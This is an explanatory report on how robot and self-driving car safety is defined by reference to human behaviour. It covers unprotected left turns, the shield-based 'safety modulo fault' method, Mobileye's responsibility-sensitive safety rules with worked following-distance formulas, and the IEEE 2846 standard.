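# Rational human behaviour as the reference standard for robot safety

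## Why a robot's safety is defined by reference to human behaviour

Robot safety aims to prevent robots from injuring people. Some of its requirements concern the machine alone, such as a limit on how hard a robot arm may press. But when a robot shares a road, factory floor or kitchen with people, whether its movements cause harm also depends on what those people do. Engineers and regulators therefore often define safety using a human model, which describes what a person will or should do in a given situation. The model can be a set of actions, a probability distribution or a program.

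### A left turn across an oncoming driver

A robot car making an unprotected left turn crosses the path of an oncoming human driver at a junction where no green arrow holds the oncoming traffic back. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours, assigns this turn the highest safety load because the car has to judge a gap in traffic, watch for people on the crosswalk and stay stable through the arc at the same time.

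Suppose the oncoming car is 90 metres away and moving at the speed limit of 50 km/h. It will reach the junction in about 6.5 seconds. The turn takes roughly half as long. In *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) timed 17 drivers in a simulator, and three quarters of the turns in front of an oncoming car took 3.24 seconds or less. If the oncoming driver keeps the same speed, the robot will have left the lane about three seconds before the other car arrives.

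Now suppose the driver is trying to hit the robot. To do so by speeding up from this distance, the car would have to accelerate at about 8.6 m/s², which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. But the driver could also swerve over the centre line while the robot waits, or follow it into the side street and ram it there, and a longer gap would not protect the robot from either. The driver could also use deception. In the simulations in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), one adversarial driver caused a collision by signalling a turn and then going straight on.

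A robot cannot turn in ordinary traffic and remain safe from hostile drivers, because it would have to keep a very large distance from every one of them (Inala, Ma and colleagues, *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, 2021). *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a worse case, in which a robot car is among two human-driven cars and no state guarantees safety if both drivers are hostile. Stopping does not guarantee safety either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crashes involving the robotaxi operator Waymo, found 24 in which another vehicle ran into the back of a robotaxi stopped at a sign or a light, and one in which a driver apparently reversed into a robotaxi on purpose, twice. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) calls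 avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision "neither meaningful nor possible".

In decision theory and control, the state is everything that matters about a scene at one instant. In the driving example of Inala and colleagues, it consists of two coordinates, a speed and a heading for each of two cars. An action is what an agent does in one time step, here a steering angle and an acceleration. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "turn if the oncoming car is more than six seconds away, otherwise wait". The safe region is the set of states that count as harmless, here those in which the cars are at least a fixed distance apart. A manoeuvre is safe if every state along the way lies in that region.

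Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to whoever is deciding, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose completing a left turn now has a utility of 1, waiting has a utility of 0 and a collision has a utility of minus 100,000. If the probability of a collision is 1 in 123,560, turning has an expected utility of about 0.19, so it is better than waiting. If a collision's utility were minus one million, waiting would be better. These utilities are invented, but the probability is based on Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the robotaxi company filed with the American road safety regulator. It records one collision of a particular kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, though a single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

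The worst case is the outcome if the other driver does whatever is worst for the robot, however unlikely. By that measure, turning scores minus 100,000 at any probability above zero. But the worst case depends on which actions the designer assumes the other driver might take. The turn at 90 metres is safe if the oncoming driver must stay in lane and may go no faster than 60 km/h, but no turn is safe if the driver may do anything the car is physically capable of.

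Conditional safety is a guarantee that no harm occurs as long as people stay within the assumed action set, which is the set of human actions against which the guarantee must hold. The broader the model of human behaviour, the larger this set. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that human drivers already make "reasonable" assumptions about how badly others might behave, because they could not drive if they had to allow for the extreme worst case. In *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) tested reasonable assumptions about people on recorded driving and found that they made safety checks less conservative without weakening their ability to verify safety. In *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety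 Concepts*, Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) described consensus on the right assumptions as elusive, and put the leading safety concepts for automated vehicles into one mathematical framework so that engineers could compare their assumptions.

### Three uses of a human model

In the example so far, the human model describes the person the robot meets. It defines what the oncoming driver might do, and the robot is safe if none of those actions leads to a crash. Car-following is a simple case. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that a driver assumes the car ahead will brake about as hard as a human would, not as hard as a race car, and recommends that automated vehicles use similar limits.

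A model can also describe a careful human in the robot's place, and the robot is then judged by whether that human would have done at least as well. Traffic law already holds human drivers to standards of this sort. California's *Vehicle Code section 21801* requires a driver turning left to yield to oncoming vehicles close enough to be a hazard until the turn can be made "with reasonable safety".

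Finally, a designer can use the model to limit the robot to actions a human might take. This is appealing partly because other people can then anticipate what the robot will do. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) collects the experiences of Tesla owners who used the company's automated driving software. Some complained that on left turns the car ignored a good gap in traffic or crept forward at the wrong moment, and one said that it did things "a human would never do".

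These uses can lead to different judgements of the same manoeuvre. Ragland, Arroyo and colleagues (2005), in *Gap acceptance for vehicles turning left across on-coming traffic*, filmed five junctions in the San Francisco Bay Area and logged 1,573 gaps. No driver took a gap shorter than 3 seconds, and none refused one longer than 12. Drivers accepted 15% of gaps of 4.1 seconds and half of those of 6.0 seconds. Suppose a robot turns into a four-second gap. Judged by what the oncoming driver has to do, the turn is safe, because the robot clears the lane in 3.24 seconds and the driver need only carry on. A careful human would presumably have waited, as most of the recorded drivers did. The turn is still within the range of human behaviour, since some drivers accepted gaps of about that length.

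Suppose instead that the robot lets a gap of 13 seconds go by on a clear road. Nobody is harmed, and a careful human could not have had fewer collisions. But none of the filmed drivers let such a gap pass, so a rule limiting the robot to human actions would exclude this behaviour. There is some reason to exclude it, because too much caution also causes problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that over-defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports a simulated left turn across dense traffic in which one planning program ended in deadlock and another waited unnecessarily.

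Timid driving doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will avoid collisions either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) rates an automated vehicle's left turns partly by the time between one car leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. That time was five seconds or more in 221 of the 266 collision-free runs, which the paper labels "ultra-conservative". Five test cases still produced collisions, and in each the vehicle braked from the start but too gently.

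The three uses of human behaviour lead to different judgements of the crash behind the Cruise recall. On 3 June 2022 a driverless Cruise car was turning left while another car approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the robot's path, so the robot braked hard. The other driver went straight on and hit the robot's right rear side. A designer could defensibly leave such a driver out of the assumed action set, since the police report put most of the fault on that driver, whose speed was "greater than is reasonable or prudent". The robot's braking is harder to defend when compared with what a person might have done in its place, because a human might have kept going and got clear. Cruise itself concluded that its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. Some designers would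 remove stopping in the middle of a junction from the robot's allowed actions. Inala and colleagues built a version of their controller that drives through the junction and brakes only on the far side.

### Rational, reasonable and average people

Whatever the model is used for, its designer must decide what kind of person it describes. A rational person chooses the action that best serves their own aims, given what they believe. A reasonable person takes the care that others can fairly expect of them. An average person does what people typically do, whether or not it is wise.

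Suppose the oncoming driver is doing 55 km/h on the 50 km/h road. If she is late for work, believes the road is clear and thinks a fine unlikely, her speed may well be rational. If most traffic on that road moves at 55, it is also average. It is harder to settle whether her speed is reasonable. She is over the limit, and a driver waiting to turn may expect her to keep to it, but one could argue that everybody who waits at that junction knows how fast the traffic moves and allows for it.

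The driver's extra 5 km/h can remove most of the robot's safety margin. If the robot begins its turn when she is 50 metres away and she is driving at the 50 km/h limit, she arrives after 3.6 seconds, about a third of a second after the robot has cleared the lane. At 55 km/h she arrives after 3.27 seconds, and the margin falls to three hundredths of a second. A designer who models only law-abiding drivers could approve that turn.

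Assuming that people act rationally does not rule out enough dangerous behaviour. A driver who wants to wreck the robot acts rationally in ramming it, so the model protects the robot only if the designer also assumes something about what the person wants. Inala and colleagues assume that the human assigns infinitely negative utility to any collision, and they use that assumption to build a formal notion of conditional safety called safety modulo fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the idea of a reasonable person, which already includes some concern for others. Their rules formalise one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when an act could harm someone. However, people disagree about what reasonable care requires, as the case of the driver at 55 shows.

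Average behaviour has the advantage of being measurable. Li, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data*, studied 466 recorded trips through junctions without traffic lights and put the critical gap for left turns, roughly the shortest that a typical driver will take, at 6.2 seconds. That is close to the midpoint that Ragland and colleagues found with roadside cameras. But drivers who had waited longer than nine seconds tended to accept a given gap more readily, and a robot that copied average behaviour would copy this impatience, even though waiting does not make a gap safer.

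### Absolute and relative definitions

"Safe enough" has to be defined before anyone can show that a robot meets it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining required behaviour* makes this the first stage of safety assurance. A standard can define it without referring to human behaviour, for example by capping the force with which a robot arm touches a person, or the number of injuries per million kilometres driven. Such limits are absolute, meaning that they stay the same however people behave.

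*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional form of absolute safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions, falls and excessive force on a human partner. It credits this approach with strong assurances on cars, drones and other machines. An inspector can also measure a force limit on a test bench, and the limit protects a careless person as well as a careful one. But a force limit doesn't settle whether the robot should touch the person at all, or which of them should give way. It also misses harms that involve no force, such as the paper's example of a robot handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. It is of little use for the left turn, because two cars meeting at 50 km/h would exceed any sensible limit on contact with people. The rule then becomes a ban on collisions, which the hostile driver makes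 impossible to guarantee.

A maximum injury rate avoids that problem by tolerating some harm. However, it applies to a fleet over a long distance and does not determine whether a car should take this gap in traffic or wait for the next one. Someone must also choose the maximum, and raw crash counts are a poor guide. According to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. Of the 186 reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the robotaxi was stopped.

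Companies therefore tend to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, according to Understanding AI. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* gives an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety figure of about 65% fewer crashes of all kinds and a Waymo figure of 94% fewer accidents with serious injuries. These figures measure different things and need not conflict, but a rule that required only "safer than a human" would not specify which measure to use, or which roads and drivers to compare. Experts told the L.A. Times that the current data reflect limited operating conditions.

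Conditional safety does not establish how often people act outside the assumed action set. On a road where most drivers speed, a robot could have a bad injury record even if its every turn would be safe if other drivers obeyed the law.

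## Safety on condition that the other person acts rationally

Some forms of conditional safety require little of other people. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes a robot controller with passive safety, meaning that the robot always stops completely before anything touches it. If every moving object nearby does the same, nothing collides. If some move carelessly or maliciously and hit the robot, it is at least standing still, which keeps the impact small.

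A robot car that suddenly stops across a lane, a few metres in front of an oncoming driver, meets this standard. *V-RVO* (2021), which presents a way for groups of robots to avoid each other, describes a stricter version called passive-friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave the other party enough time to stop or replan.

How much time is enough depends on when the other person starts to brake and how hard they brake. Inala and colleagues proposed a definition called safety modulo fault, which uses a model of the person's decisions to specify this. In this model, the person prevents any collision they can, and otherwise takes a known kind of evasive action, such as braking. The robot must be safe with anyone who behaves this way.

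Inala and colleagues object to guaranteeing safety against a trained program's predictions of what people will do, because the guarantee fails for any behaviour missing from the training data, and driving may differ between regions. Their own definition requires the designer to know only what people do when a collision threatens. The definition also differs from responsibility-sensitive safety, which sets rules for the robot's own actions.

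### A person who plans for the worst

The model has one robot and one person, who move alternately. Real drivers act at the same time, but the difference is small if the time steps are short. At step t the robot takes an action rₜ in state xₜ, which produces an intermediate state xₜ′. The person responds with an action hₜ, which produces the next state:

xₜ′ = fᴿ(xₜ, rₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = fᴴ(xₜ′, hₜ)

The functions fᴿ and fᴴ describe how the two vehicles move.

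The person decides by maximin, choosing the plan whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst case covers only the robot actions that the person anticipates, a set written here as A. At x₀′ the person looks for the sequence of actions that achieves

max over h₀, h₁, … of [ min over r₁, r₂, … in A of Σₜ γᵗ U(xₜ′, hₜ, xₜ₊₁) ]

Here U is the person's utility for one step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later steps less weight. The person carries out only h₀, sees what the robot does, and plans again. For instance, a driver who thinks the robot might stop in her lane compares her options by how each would turn out if it did.

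The designer does not know the person's utilities or which robot actions they anticipate. Three assumptions make up for this.

One assumption is that any state outside the safe region S counts as a collision and has infinitely negative utility. A person who has a plan that avoids a collision, whatever the robot does within A, will therefore follow such a plan. The rest of the person's utility function U is unspecified. A driver may be in a hurry or dislike robots, as long as she still puts avoiding a collision first. *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, an undated and apparently earlier draft by Inala, Ma and colleagues, points out that she need not find the best plan, because any plan whose worst-case utility is above minus infinity is sufficient.

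The designer also assumes that the person anticipates the robot's backup action, written b. If b is gradual braking in a straight line, the driver always allows for the robot slowing to a stop.

The remaining assumption concerns a person who has no plan that guarantees safety. Every plan then has a worst-case value of minus infinity, so maximin can't predict which one she will choose. A nervous driver could be in this position on a quiet road if she believed that the robot might swerve at her at any moment. The draft assumed only that the person considers at least one action from a known backup set, B, so this driver could still choose an action outside it. The later version assumes that she takes some action in B. The set might contain every action that slows the car at a certain rate or faster, whatever the steering.

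With these assumptions, a robot policy πᴿ is safe modulo fault for a set of starting states X₀ if the following holds:

for every human policy πᴴ that satisfies the assumptions, and every x₀ in X₀: xₜ ∈ S and xₜ′ ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

The robot and the person never reach an unsafe state as long as the person meets the assumptions. The starting states must be safe equilibria, which are safe states that do not change if the robot takes action b and the person takes any action in B. In driving, these are states where both cars are at rest. Without a restriction like this, no policy would qualify, because none could prevent a crash when the robot starts out about to hit a wall.

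### Choosing what to assume about the person

According to Inala and colleagues, a collision might still happen either because the person had a safe course of action and did not take it, or because the robot did something the person had not anticipated. A designer can guard against mistakes about A and B by deliberately underestimating A and overestimating B.

Suppose the designer assumes drivers expect that the robot might brake or might swerve onto the verge. The robot may then rely on people leaving room for a swerve, and a driver who never thought of one will not have left any. If the designer assumes that people anticipate only braking, the robot relies only on people allowing for braking. This is still safe if a person anticipates more, because either they still have a plan that works, which also allows for braking, or they have none and take an action from B.

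The backup set should be large because the robot has to be safe against every action in it. In the left-turn example, with the oncoming car 90 metres away at 50 km/h, suppose the robot would stop in the oncoming lane if it braked during the turn. Ignoring reaction time, a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² stops in about 48 metres, and one who brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 96. If B contains only decelerations of 2 m/s² or more, the robot may enter the lane. If the designer adds gentler braking, down to 1 m/s², the robot must wait, which also protects drivers who brake that gently.

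The designer cannot enlarge B without limit, however. If B included continuing at a constant speed, the robot could never establish that a moving driver would stop, and it could only brake whenever one was near. Inala and colleagues therefore consider a backup set of actions such as braking necessary to keep the robot from being overly conservative.

### How the shield works

Inala and colleagues make a controller safe modulo fault by adding a shield to any controller that gets the robot to its destination. The shield is a program that checks each proposed action and substitutes the backup action when it cannot guarantee safety. The researchers adapted model predictive shielding, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) applies to controllers that have learned by trial and error, without assuming anything about them. The controller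 can be an unchecked neural network, because safety depends only on the shield and the backup policy.

The technique relies on recoverable states, from which the backup policy can still keep the robot safe. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a robot whose backup policy is to halt, which avoids a collision only if the robot still has enough distance to stop. The shield lets the controller act as long as the next state is recoverable. When people are involved, a designer can require that state to be recoverable even if a person acts in the worst possible way, as *SHARP* (2021) does. Inala and colleagues require this only for the person's backup actions.

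Suppose the controller proposes to pull into the oncoming lane. The shield first computes the state this would lead to. It then works out what could happen over the next k steps (the designer sets k) if the robot braked at every step and the person took any sequence of actions from B. There are infinitely many such sequences, since the person can brake a little harder or steer a little differently each time, so the shield uses over-approximation, which means it computes a region certain to contain every state they could lead to.

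In their experiments, Inala and colleagues let B contain decelerations between 0.5 and 1, in the units of the simulation, and steering angles within π/10 (18 degrees) of straight ahead. In a simplified example without steering, if the person's car has a speed of 2 and each step lasts one unit of time, its speed is between 1 and 1.5 after one step and between 0 and 1 after two. After four steps it must have stopped, between 3 and 5 units from where it started.

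Ranges like these are quick to compute, but they include combinations that cannot occur. After two steps the car may have travelled 3.5 units or it may have stopped, but not both, because only a driver who braked gently could have got so far. Because the shield also checks these impossible combinations, it may reject a safe action, but it will not approve one that leads to an unrecoverable state.

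The shield approves the proposed action if every state in the region is safe at every step and both cars are certain to be at rest by the end. Otherwise the robot brakes, and the shield checks the controller's next proposal one step later. Inala and colleagues illustrate one simulated run in which the robot crosses a junction ahead of a person who would have to brake only slightly to avoid it. In another, the person reaches the junction first, and the shield makes the robot brake and let them through.

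Shields of this kind can be too cautious even when the backup set is well chosen. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them and found that part of the problem is that they check whether the backup manoeuvre would work rather than whether carrying on would be safe. Halfway through a left turn, for example, the safest course may be to keep driving, but the shield may brake because it cannot show that braking one step later would be safe.

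Model predictive shielding considers only a switch to the backup policy after one time step. The gatekeeper method looks for the latest time at which the switch would still work. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in others. Their proof does not involve a second agent with expectations about the robot, and it might not carry over to safety modulo fault. Under that standard the person only has to anticipate braking, so a robot that planned to drive on for three seconds before braking could do something the person had not allowed for.

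### Why the guarantee holds

Inala and colleagues prove that the shielded robot is safe modulo fault whatever controller it uses, provided the computed region contains every reachable state. This is because, whenever the person is about to act, either the state is recoverable or the person has a plan that avoids a collision in every case they anticipate. This condition is true at the start and remains true after every move.

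If the person has such a plan, she follows one, because a collision has a utility of minus infinity, and the next state is therefore safe. If the shield then approves the controller's action, the robot's move leads to a recoverable state. If it does not, the robot brakes, and the rest of her plan still works because she anticipated braking. The condition is true in both cases.

Suppose instead that she has no such plan. Then the state must be recoverable, and she takes an action from B. The shield has already checked every action in B, so the next state is safe. The robot then either brakes, which leads to a recoverable state, or takes the controller's action, which the shield allows only if the resulting state is recoverable. So the condition holds after every round, and no collision occurs in any round.

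Earlier shields use similar reasoning. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) argues that a robot in a recoverable state can stay safe indefinitely because its backup controller can always take over. Safety modulo fault adds a person whose choices the robot does not control.

The proof also shows why the robot does not have to predict when the person will brake. The shield calculates what happens if both brake immediately. The oncoming driver may actually hold her speed for another second or two. The model allows this because a rational driver delays only while she still has a safe plan. The guarantee does not cover a driver who delays by mistake.

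The designer must also know how both vehicles move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) drops this requirement for a machine acting alone. Its method estimates the machine's motion from data with a statistical model that gives a margin of uncertainty for each prediction. It accepts states that are recoverable with high probability, so the guarantee is also probabilistic.

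### Experiments with simulated and real people

Inala and colleagues tested their shield in a driving simulation on three tasks in which the robot and a person compete for the same space. In the merge task their lanes join, in the crossing task their paths cross at a junction, and in the turn task the robot makes an unprotected left turn. The robot's controller steered it toward its goal as fast as possible and ignored people.

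Inala and colleagues compared this aggressive controller with and without the shield. They also tested a predictive controller, designed by hand to avoid people. It predicted that the person would keep the same speed and direction, and searched for actions that made progress without a predicted collision.

The simulated people followed the social force model, in which a pedestrian is drawn towards a goal and pushed away from obstacles and other people. The results are averages over 100 simulated runs. Without the shield, the aggressive controller had a very high rate of unsafe runs. The predictive controller had a lower but nonzero rate and took much longer to reach its goal. The shielded controller was always safe and took only slightly longer than the unshielded one.

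The perfect safety record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Inala and colleagues chose the backup action and backup set to be as aggressive as possible while still keeping the simulated people safe, which partly guaranteed success with those same simulated people. The shielded robot was also much faster than the predictive controller, which is more informative.

They then asked 18 people to drive the human's car with keyboard arrow keys, and told them to put safety first but drive aggressively and try to reach the goal before the robot. The unshielded controller was again frequently unsafe. The shielded robot reached its goal much faster than the predictive controller but was somewhat less safe. Inala and colleagues attribute the difference in safety to the aggressive settings, which they had tuned on simulated people, and suggest that more conservative settings based on real driving data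 would improve safety.

That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. If the theorem is correct and the program implements it faithfully, every unsafe run with the shield means that somebody broke an assumption. A user may have braked more gently than 0.5 units or steered more sharply than 18 degrees, and a larger backup set would cover both cases. But a user may also have failed to brake in time, and a larger set gives no guarantee against that. People racing a robot with arrow keys cannot get hurt, so they may not treat a collision as infinitely bad. Eighteen such users are also weak evidence of how drivers behave on real roads.

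Designers can also change the backup action to suit the place. Stopping in a highway lane is dangerous, so Inala and colleagues tried a version in which the robot pulled over while a simulated person joined from a slip road. This version was always safe, and again much faster than the predictive controller. They also compared the original shield with the version that drives through a junction before braking. Both were always safe with simulated people. The new version took slightly longer to reach its goal, but it never stopped in the junction.

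Changing the robot's backup action also changes what the person has to anticipate. If the backup action is to keep going until the robot has cleared the junction, the guarantee covers only drivers who allow for this.

### What "fault" means

The draft used the word "fault" in its ordinary sense. Inala and colleagues wanted to define the expected actions so that anyone who had an accident because they failed to take them could reasonably be held responsible. The published version keeps the term but uses it only to mark the limit of the guarantee. In mathematics, "modulo" means "apart from", so a robot that is safe modulo fault is safe except when the person does not act as assumed.

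The change makes sense because the designer chooses the backup set B from what Inala and colleagues call intuitions about human behaviour, which are a poor basis for assigning blame. Suppose B contains only decelerations of 2 m/s² or more, and the robot pulls out in front of an elderly driver who brakes at 1 m/s² and hits it. The guarantee doesn't cover this collision, but a court might well blame the robot for cutting in. A driver doing 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone may be breaking the law, but the guarantee still covers her if she brakes hard enough when she has to, because the shield starts its calculation from her actual speed.

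Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, study responsibility more directly. They use driving data to estimate how drivers share the work of avoiding a collision, and let the shares depend on the scene. They propose using their method to control automated vehicles and to analyse unsafe driving after the event. But the shares describe what drivers do, and can't by themselves show whether a driver who does less than their usual share deserves blame.

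### Learning the backup set from data

Inala and colleagues left inferring the shield's settings automatically to future work. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) studied the closely related problem of learning from recorded driving what people do when their safety is threatened. Each entry in their data pairs a state (the positions and movements of two cars) with what one of the drivers did. From these pairs they learn a rule that assigns a set of possible actions to each state. The set must contain everything the recorded drivers did in that state, but it must also be as small as possible, since otherwise it could contain every action the car is capable of.

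To make the learning manageable, Leung and colleagues assume that reasonable drivers avoid situations where they could no longer prevent a collision. For example, these drivers do not approach an obstacle too fast to stop or steer around it.

They then use the learned sets in a worst-case calculation called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It treats the encounter as a game in which one car tries to avoid a collision and the other tries to cause one, and computes how close the cars would come if both played perfectly. The standard version allows the hostile car any physically possible action, but theirs allows only actions from the learned set. In tests on highway driving data, the resulting safety concept was less conservative than other common ones.

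In safety modulo fault, Inala and colleagues let the person do anything while they still have a safe plan, and restrict them to the backup set only when they have none. Leung and colleagues instead restrict the driver in every state, but within those restrictions the driver may be trying to crash. Their data come only from interactions that ended safely, so drivers who froze or braked too late in an emergency and collided are missing. A safety guarantee is most likely to fail with drivers like these.

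*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) drops the assumption that the human acts rationally. It predicts what the human will do, then assumes the human will deviate from this prediction in whatever way is worst for the robot, within certain bounds. A robot that is safe in this worst case is safe against every other response within the bounds, including irrational ones. But the designer still has to decide how wide the bounds should be.

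## Fixed rules about what a robot may assume of people

If every designer chooses their own bounds on human behaviour, cars from two companies can use different definitions of a safe gap on the same road. Some engineers have therefore tried to fix the assumptions in rules for every robot of a given kind. Such rules exist for cars and for factory robots, and their assumptions about people are very different.

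### Five rules of careful driving

Responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* begins with the difficulty of showing through test drives that a car is safe. Human driving causes roughly one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a robot is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead wanted rules from which engineers could prove that a car drives carefully.

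"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" formalises five common-sense driving rules: don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Most of the mathematics depends on a safe distance between two cars. When the cars are closer than that, the situation is dangerous and both must make a "proper response". During a short response time, the car behind may do anything except accelerate beyond a set limit. It must then brake at a set rate or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the situation is dangerous. The car in front must not brake harder than a set limit.

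RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, because two cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, and a car following another in its lane is always too close sideways. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. If a robot recklessly starts to cut in just in front of another driver, the sideways distance is the last to become too short, so RSS requires the robot to stop moving sideways.

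A green light gives a car priority at a junction but does not entitle it to hit someone. The robot must stop for a car stuck in the junction on a red light if it has room. The rule about avoidable accidents also applies when other people misbehave. If another driver does not make the proper response, the robot predicts where that driver will go at their current acceleration. It must then take evasive action if some manoeuvre would avoid the collision without breaking its duties to anyone else.

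Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road makes the proper response, no cars collide, an outcome they call "utopia". This holds because two cars can collide only in a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins when the distance between them is still just safe. That distance is long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends when the distance is safe again or the cars have stopped closing in on each other, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

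*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the lengthwise part of RSS is safe and optimal. Its method also turns the formal model into Python code so that engineers can test in simulation whether cars behave as the model predicts.

### The safe following distance

Suppose a car at speed v₁ follows another at speed v₂. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate B, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect. It stops after travelling

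v₂² / 2B

The rear car reacts only after the response time ρ. At worst it spends that time accelerating at the highest permitted rate, a, so it travels v₁ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v₁ + aρ. It then brakes at b, the gentlest rate that the proper response permits, and travels a further

(v₁ + aρ)² / 2b

before it stops. The front car brakes harder than the rear one, so once their speeds are equal the gap shrinks until both are at rest. It is therefore enough to check that the rear car stops short of the front car. The smallest safe distance is the rear car's total travel minus the front car's:

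d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car travels 21 metres before it brakes, reaching 22 m/s, and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or about 2.8 seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

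Of those 56.5 metres, 11.5 come from assuming that the rear car speeds up for a second before it brakes. If it held its speed during that second, it would need 45 metres.

### Which numbers describe the person

When the robot is behind, B is the only parameter that describes the human. The robot's manufacturer can measure the other three, which describe the robot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a robot usually responds faster than a human driver and can brake more effectively. If it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², the safe distance in the example falls to 22 metres.

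When the human is behind, B becomes a limit on the robot's own braking, and the response time, acceleration and gentlest braking describe the human. If the original values are right for human drivers, a robot that changes lane in front of a human driving at the same speed must leave a gap of 56.5 metres. Once the robot is in the lane, the human is responsible for keeping the distance, and the robot's main duty is not to brake harder than B.

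RSS therefore relies more on the judgement of a driver behind the robot than on that of a driver in front. The robot will not hit a driver in front who is drunk or brakes out of spite, as long as that driver brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. A driver behind has to notice that the robot is braking and respond in time.

The left turn also relies on the other driver's response. Under RSS, a car without priority may enter a junction if the car with priority could still stop in time. With the values above, an oncoming driver at 50 km/h needs about 46 metres to stop. A robot could therefore begin its turn when she is 50 metres away, even if it might have to stop in her lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend this reliance because they think it would be overcautious in most societies to require that nobody else ever have to adjust their driving.

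RSS treats pedestrians in a similar way, with different parameters. For example, a person standing in a residential street might set off in any direction. With a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person could travel 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius.

Another example is a pedestrian waiting on the pavement at a red light. A car with a green light may assume that the pedestrian will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If they step out too late for that, the car might hit them, but it is not responsible under RSS. The assumption describes what pedestrians ought to do, and the example makes no exception for children.

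These parameters are hard to set. A higher B protects the robot against more drivers but makes it leave longer gaps, and with an unlimited B it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the values, because they determine what any driver, human or robot, may assume about others.

### A standard without values

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out what safety models for automated vehicles must assume about other road users. In an overview of the final draft, IEEE (2022) defined behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

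This definition does not mention rationality or the law. If drivers run red lights at a measurable rate, running a red light is reasonably foreseeable, however foolish it is. The standard's scenarios therefore include pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore someone else's right of way.

For each scenario, IEEE 2846 lists the quantities that a safety model must bound. An earlier IEEE status report (2021) lists speed, heading, rate of turning, braking and response time among them. When the automated vehicle follows another road user, its model must assume a maximum braking rate for the one ahead. When someone is also following behind, the model must assume that person's maximum acceleration, minimum braking and maximum response time. These four bounds are the four parameters in the RSS formula. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the bounds include walking speed, how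 quickly the person can change direction, and response time. At a junction where a bus or a hedge blocks the view, similar bounds apply to people the vehicle cannot yet see.

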